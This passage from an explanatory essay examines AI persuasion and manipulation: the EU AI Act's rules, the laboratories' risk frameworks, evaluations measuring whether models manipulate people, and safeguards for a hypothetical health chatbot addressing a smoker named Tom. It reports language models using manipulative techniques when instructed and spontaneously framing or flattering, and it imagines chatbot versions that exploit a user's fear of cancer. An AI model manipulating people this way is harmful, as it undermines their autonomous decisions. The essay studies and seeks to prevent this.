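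Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation adds two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Neither deals with persuasion. The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

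There has been little chance to see how the ban on manipulation works in practice. In the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices. But the consultation took place in 2025, before enforcement began, and the states cited a lack of practical experience and concrete cases. Their answers are a reason to wait for evidence, not evidence that the ban is adequate. The hardest thing to prove may be that a technique impaired someone's decision, because a record of the conversation doesn't show what the person would have decided without the technique. A randomised comparison of two versions of a chatbot could help, if the company had run one and an authority could obtain the results.

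### How two laboratories treat the risk

Companies that develop the underlying models also decide for themselves which dangers to test for before release. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

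OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The original framework tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI reserves these categories for risks of severe harm that are plausible, measurable and new, and whose effects would be immediate or irreversible. It said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (which sets out how its models should behave), by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

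There is a reasonable case for this approach, because a biological weapon can kill people as soon as somebody uses it, while political persuasion usually works gradually and its effects depend on who uses the model and how many people listen. But rules on use do not measure how persuasive a model has become, and investigators usually find an influence operation only after it has started. Changes in training can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it much larger, so regular measurements would be useful even if persuasion never met OpenAI's criteria for severe harm.

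This difference matters less now because of EU law. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address several risks of large-scale harm, and the European Commission lists harmful manipulation as one of them. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026, regardless of what a company's own framework covers.

None of these thresholds would help Tom much, because a single health chatbot that frightens a few thousand smokers is unlikely to cause harm on the scale either laboratory has in mind. The rules that matter in cases like his are those for the finished product.

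### Testing for manipulation with people

To test for manipulation, researchers have to distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people from how often it succeeds. Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call these *propensity* and *efficacy*. They studied an AI model's conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They told the model to use manipulative techniques in only some of the conversations, counted the techniques in the transcripts, and measured changes in what people believed and did.

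The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it could change participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used them did not consistently predict its success, so a developer can't assume that halving a chatbot's manipulative phrases would halve the danger. Results also differed between countries and topics, so a test on American investors may reveal little about British patients.

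The health studies included choices between dietary supplements, so they are relevant to the sales version of Tom's chatbot. DeepMind reported that the model was least effective at harmful manipulation on health topics. This is somewhat reassuring, but the participants were choosing supplements in an experiment. Tom has told the chatbot about his family history of cancer, and a frightened person may respond differently.

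### Persuasion that nobody requested

A chatbot may also use persuasive techniques when its developer has not asked it to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for this in ordinary requests for information and advice. They took 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, about marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each into a one-sentence question. A language model then played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional, while one of five models answered. The resulting 6,000 conversations included a comparison set in which the researchers told the answering model to be persuasive.

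Another model labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Of the 7,657 replies written without an instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one technique. The researchers also labelled 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts.

| | AI replies | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |

The figure of almost 100% is weak evidence of how often models manipulate people, because the list of techniques includes logic and evidence. A model that gives a reason for its answer to a tax question has used a persuasive technique by this definition, though most people would want the reason. AI replies also tend to be long, so they have room for more techniques than a short Reddit comment.

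*Framing*, or presenting information to emphasise one side of it, appeared in 34.3% of AI replies, about 29 percentage points more than in human comments. People used negative emotions and personal experience more often, and only people used threats. On this evidence, an ordinary chatbot is more likely than a stranger on Reddit to influence Tom by what it emphasises, and less likely to frighten him.

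The models offered encouragement in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% of replies overall, and they also gave more affirmation and compliments when the subject was mental health. This is probably what a distressed person needs in most cases. But a developer who removes emotional arguments from a chatbot's store of arguments has not removed emotional influence, because the underlying model may add its own when Tom mentions his father.

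Poungpeth and colleagues simulated the users, so the audit can't show whether any of these techniques changed a real person's mind. It measures something like a model's propensity to use them, and the DeepMind studies give a reason not to treat propensity as a measure of effect. The labels are also uncertain. Two human experts who labelled a sample of AI replies agreed well overall, but only moderately when every technique counted equally, which suggests that the rarer techniques are hard to identify.

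### Limits that a developer can build in

Laws and tests mostly catch bad systems after they have been designed. Developers can also limit which arguments a chatbot may use and how it chooses them. The table compares five such limits.

| Limit | Main risk it addresses | Cost in persuasion | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only checked claims | Falsehoods | Small if the facts support the goal | Partly tested |
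| Show counterarguments | One-sided selection | About zero on average, but variable | Effect on persuasion tested, protection not |
| Restrict which user traits guide selection | Profiling and exploited fears | Probably small | Cost tested, protection not |
| Let users contest the graph | Mistaken reasoning about the user or the subject | Unknown | Proposed |
| Check whether emotional appeals are justified | Disproportionate fear or guilt | Unknown | Criteria tested, safeguard not |

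#### Only checked claims

The older chatbots could use only arguments from a fixed store, so people could check every claim in advance. Systems built on language models need another way to control their sources. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, which must trace every substantive claim to a database of over three million pieces of evidence from school and college debates. Several AI agents search the database, draft arguments and criticise each other's drafts.

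Five experienced debate coaches compared three of DeepDebater's arguments with three written by people, without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, they rated DeepDebater's arguments 4.32 for quality and 4.45 for factual accuracy, and the human ones 3.65 and 3.98. A system can therefore trace its claims to sources and still produce arguments that experts rate highly. But the human arguments also came from the evidence database, so the comparison does not show how much requiring sources reduces argument quality, and nobody measured whether the arguments changed anyone's beliefs.

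A traceable claim can also be false, because debaters choose evidence that helps them win. For a health chatbot, the database would have to contain claims that medical experts had checked. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this requirement would reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness only a little when the facts support its case and much more when they don't, which is the effect a safeguard should have.

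A rule of this kind would stop the alarmist and sales versions from telling Tom that he is almost certain to die. It would not stop a chatbot from telling him only the most frightening truths, or require it to correct him if he already overestimated his risk.

#### Counterarguments in view

A chatbot that had to show counterarguments would tell Tom, for example, that many people gain weight when they stop smoking. In the message studies, including opposing arguments made no difference to persuasion on average, and refuting them usually increased it. The rule would therefore do little to make a chatbot with a good case less persuasive, but the sales version would have to say that the supplement can't replace an inhaler.

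The weakness is that the developer chooses which counterarguments to show. A chatbot can raise an objection it can easily answer and leave out the one that would defeat its case, as the persuader did by never mentioning that Alex changes batteries at home. A stricter rule would require the chatbot to show the strongest objection it cannot answer.

Argument graphs are useful here even though they predict persuasion poorly. If the chatbot's arguments are in a graph, an auditor can list every attack on its recommendation and compare the list with what Tom saw. Someone outside the company would have to help draw the graph, because this comparison can't uncover objections that were left out of the graph itself. Whether such a display would protect people from manipulation remains to be tested.

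#### Which traits may guide selection

A developer could allow a chatbot to use concerns that people name when asked, and forbid it from inferring fears, illnesses or personality traits. The chatbot could ask Tom whether he would rather talk about his health, his fitness or the money he spends on cigarettes. In the trial with meat eaters, the version that used only arguments about each person's stated concern did better than the one that mixed concerns.

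A system that gives up further profiling seems to lose little persuasive power, since personal information added little in the large British trial. But that trial concerned political issues, and a fear as strong as Tom's might help a persuader more than his age or party would.

The European Commission explains that EU law already bars online political advertisers from profiling people by special categories of personal data, and lets them target people only with data collected from them and with their explicit consent. A similar rule for health chatbots would leave one difficult case. Tom brought up his father's death himself, but he did so to explain his situation, which doesn't mean he agreed to let the chatbot use it to overcome his resistance.

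The rule is also easier to apply to a chatbot that uses a separate program to choose arguments, because a developer can withhold information from that program. A language model that takes the whole conversation as input also receives what Tom wrote about his father, and may respond to it despite the rule.

#### Letting users contest the reasoning

Tom should be able to correct the chatbot if it has misunderstood him. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that this takes more than an explanation. The person must have grounds for an objection and a way to discuss it with the system, and the system must be able to change its reasoning if the objection succeeds.

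Their example is a program that refuses loans to people without continuous employment. An applicant who has taken parental leave could contest the refusal or the program's inference that leave breaks continuous employment. A regulator could contest the general rule. If the objection succeeds, the developer adds an exception for parental leave.

Tom could use the same approach. Suppose the chatbot recommends nicotine patches, he objects that they give him a rash, and it replies that a newer brand is gentler. If he answers that the newer brand caused the rash, his answer defeats the chatbot's reply, and the recommendation is no longer acceptable under Dung's theory. A contestable chatbot would have to withdraw it. He could also contest the inference about his fears by saying that he worries much more about money than cancer.

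Misusing such corrections can help a persuasion system achieve its goal. SPA, the early agent that argued about master's degrees, used a listener's reply to help it choose a better argument. If Tom's chatbot did only that, his objection would make it more persuasive but no more likely to change its recommendation. Contestability therefore requires that some objections can defeat the chatbot's goal, which could make it much less persuasive whenever users are right. Leofante and colleagues propose the approach in a position paper and do not test it on a persuasion system.

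#### Whether an emotional appeal is justified

Banning appeals to fear altogether would be excessive, because smoking is dangerous and some fear of it is reasonable. Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, set out ways to distinguish justified appeals from unjustified ones. They ask how far the facts logically support the argument, and then apply three criteria to the emotion:

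- whether this type of emotion fits the situation;
- whether its strength is in proportion to the evidence;
- whether the appeal is acceptable by social and cultural norms.

Suppose the chatbot tells Tom, "Your grandchildren will watch you die the way you watched your father." Fear fits the situation, since smoking does cause lung cancer. But the appeal is too strong, because it presents a risk as a certainty. Even if the chatbot stated the risk correctly, many people would find it cruel to use his father's death this way. The criteria separate these complaints, which a single rating would combine.

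Chen and Eger collected human ratings of 1,176 argument-context pairs. The pairs came from British parliamentary debates and everyday debate topics, and some were variants in which language models had changed the emotion or the facts. People's overall judgment of whether an emotional appeal was justified was most closely associated with how proportionate and socially acceptable they found it. Stronger appeals were not necessarily judged less justified, so a cap on emotional intensity would block some reasonable warnings.

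People did not always consider an appeal completely unjustified when the facts gave the argument no logical support. A filter trained on such ratings would learn to accept what people tolerate, which may be more than good reasoning allows, and the sales version benefits from that leniency.

An automatic filter is not ready yet either. The two language models that Chen and Eger tested, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the human ratings only weakly, especially on the criteria about emotion. Larger models may do better. For now, a company could have people check a fixed set of emotional arguments against these criteria, but it could not rely on either model to judge a new appeal to Tom's fear during a conversation.
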